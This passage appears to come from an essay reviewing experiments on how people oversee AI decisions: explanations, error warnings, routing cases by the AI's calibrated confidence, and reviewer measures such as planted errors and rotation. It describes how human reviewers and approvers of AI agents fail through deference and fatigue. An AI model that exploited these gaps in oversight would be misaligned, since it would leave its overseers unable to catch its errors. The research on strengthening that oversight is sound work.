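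By following the AI, participants corrected an average of 0.6 of their own mistakes but abandoned an average of 1.0 correct answers, so consulting it made them less accurate. Seeing explanations was only weakly correlated with abandoning correct answers (0.105), and a correlation that small could easily be chance in a group of this size.

The paper's main finding is about how well people felt they understood the AI, which explanations increased slightly. In the paper's statistical model, this feeling increased how often people gave up a correct answer, by a net 0.17 on the model's scale. Its direct effect was a reduction of 0.26, but people who felt they understood the AI also thought it more competent, which added 0.21, and held it more responsible for the outcome, which added 0.22.

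Matschak and colleagues measured these feelings after the task, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. Someone who followed the AI throughout might call it competent afterwards to justify doing so. Still, the link with responsibility is worrying for anyone who hopes that explanations will lead users to treat AI as a tool again. An explanation should help the user judge the result, but some users may instead treat the system as a colleague who has done the thinking and will answer for it. Reading explanations also takes time on every case, and it saves time overall only if it replaces a longer check.

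### Telling people that the machine makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, since it takes a few seconds and an organisation may need to give it only once. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were in the majority in pictures of tissue. An AI suggested a diagnosis for 60 samples. It was always wrong about the ten samples of one kind, in which the majority was narrow (60 per cent to 40). Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples without the AI.

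In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. While the AI was on, these groups misdiagnosed 13, 20 and 29 per cent, respectively, of the samples the AI got wrong. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically clear, and only in the later trials with the AI. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30 per cent to 17 per cent.

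The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that had no AI. This time the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Warned participants misdiagnosed 32 per cent of the samples the AI got wrong and unwarned participants 35 per cent, while people working alone misdiagnosed only 4 per cent. On equally close samples where the AI's advice was right, people who had it made mistakes 3 to 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for people without it.

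In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of the participants with AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17. They still followed it on samples that people without AI diagnosed easily, so ignorance of its weaknesses doesn't explain these errors. A reviewer can learn from a warning like this one that some of the answers are bad, but not which ones.

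The mistakes also continued after the researchers switched the AI off. Unwarned participants then misdiagnosed 24 per cent of the samples it had always got wrong, compared with 15 per cent for warned participants and 6 per cent for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group was clearly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ clearly from each other, so the evidence for that protection is weak. The task took about 13 minutes, so a radiologist who had used a detector for years might need more than a morning without it to judge scans independently again.

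A company could use such a warning to help meet the European AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This would not change the view of AI as a tool. The company would be telling users to exercise judgement without giving them more time or information to do so, and if something went wrong, it could point out that it had told them to be careful.

### Giving each case to whoever does better

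After the radiology experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist, not to both. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to divide the cases and tested the result on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up.

The method needs an AI whose confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, 90 per cent of the statements it rates 90 per cent likely to be true are true. The researchers can then calculate how often the AI would be right by itself. It would be right 90 per cent of the time on those statements, and also on the ones it rates 10 per cent likely, which it would call false. On statements it rates 50 per cent likely, it would be right half the time. The researchers then measure how often people are right when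 they see each rating, and assign the statements with that rating to whichever is right more often, the people or the AI.

Suppose an AI rates 1,000 statements, 600 at 90 per cent and 400 at 50 per cent. People who see the ratings get 85 per cent of the first group right, because they sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. They get 62 per cent of the second group right, because they can search for the answer.

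- If the AI decides everything, it gets 540 + 200 = 740 right.
- If people decide everything, they get 510 + 248 = 758 right.
- If the AI decides the first group and people the second, they get 540 + 248 = 788 right.

The 62 per cent comes from the experiment, and the other numbers are invented. In the experiment, people did better than the AI when its rating was between 33 and 69 per cent, and worse when it was more confident in either direction. The researchers then tried several arrangements on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements in all. The times below are averages over all statements, including those no person looked at.

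| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's ratings | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's ratings | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | None |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its ratings | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its ratings | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best arrangement was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but it beat having people decide every case and took less than half as much of their time. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Once the researchers divided the cases, showing people the AI's rating added almost nothing, so the arrangement involves very little collaboration.

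People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting participants to weigh the AI's rating properly would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, judged their own evidence fairly well but discounted the AI's. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, a remedy tested on amateurs might not suit a hospital.

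This experiment used GPT-4o, from 2024. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from the middle of that year, with web access. By itself, the new model was right on 86.4 per cent of statements. If people saw its ratings and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent, as expected from the condition for review to help. Under the best division of cases between people and the AI, people would decide about one statement in seven and accuracy would reach 86.7 per cent. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given rating from the new model as they did to the same rating from the old one.

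Dividing the cases has drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't include. Nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. If a hospital let its software clear every scan it was at least 95 per cent sure was healthy, up to one in 20 of those patients could go home with a missed illness. The hospital would also have to keep checking some of the automated cases, or it would not know whether the software's confidence was still reliable after a winter with many pneumonia cases. Radiologists would see only the doubtful scans, so juniors would rarely see a plainly healthy lung and would have trouble learning what one looks like.

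The method doesn't work for judgement calls, because an AI's confidence can be calibrated only on questions that have a right answer. If an AI said it was 90 per cent sure that yield per hectare matters more than yield per dollar, there would be no fact to check that against.

Under this remedy, the software is no longer just a tool in the confident cases, because no person exercises judgement over them. In the doubtful cases, it is more fully a tool than under most forms of review, because a person makes the decision instead of approving one. Responsibility is also easier to trace. If the software wrongly clears a scan, the hospital that chose the threshold is responsible, and nobody can blame a radiologist for approving the result.

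The experiment still has some practical use where a law or a hospital requires a person to decide every case. Showing people the AI's ratings raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. A display with three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as exact percentages.

### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures that an organisation can take without changing the software, including planted errors, rotation, regular work without AI, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval. They argue that such measures would keep working after approval fatigue sets in, because reviewers don't have to notice their own tiredness. The argument is reasonable, but their position paper draws on research into other kinds of work and doesn't test any of the measures on people overseeing AI agents.

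Of these designs, planting errors is the closest to a tested method. A hospital could take old scans with confirmed tumours, remove the software's marks, and mix them in with the day's work. If a radiologist reads 100 scans a day and two are planted, the extra reading takes about 2 per cent of their time. Over 20 working days they would see 40 planted scans. If they catch 30, their true detection rate is probably between 60 and 86 per cent, which is precise enough to identify someone who has stopped looking but not to rank colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

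Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that planted errors can be used to measure how well people review. It didn't test whether people review better when they know some errors are planted. They might, since it is easier to keep looking for errors when you sometimes find one. They might also learn to recognise the planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

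Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. It could relieve fatigue and provide the regular unaided practice that the paper recommends for preserving skill. A radiologist who reads without the software every Monday morning still gets through scans, so the hospital loses only the time the software would have saved and the hours spent arranging the schedule. Patients can still benefit from the software if it checks their scans after the radiologist records an answer. The hospital would then also have a weekly record of how well its staff read unaided. If it assigned some radiologists to this routine at random, it could find out whether practice prevents the kind of decline reported in colonoscopy.

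Practising without AI fits the view of AI as a tool, because it maintains the skill people need to judge a tool's results. Organisations that plant errors in the work under review are more sceptical, because they measure whether reviewers are checking instead of assuming that approval shows it.

The hardest measure to apply to AI agents is keeping the reviewer separate from the people who benefit from approval. In a hospital, this might mean that the manager responsible for the number of scans per day doesn't also decide how carefully radiologists must check them. But the programmer who approves an agent's requests is usually the person who wants the job finished. A colleague with no stake in the job would have more reason to refuse, but would first have to catch up on the agent's work. If catching up takes five minutes per request and there are 50 requests in an afternoon, the colleague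 would need more than four hours. A team would have time for this only with the few actions it can't undo.
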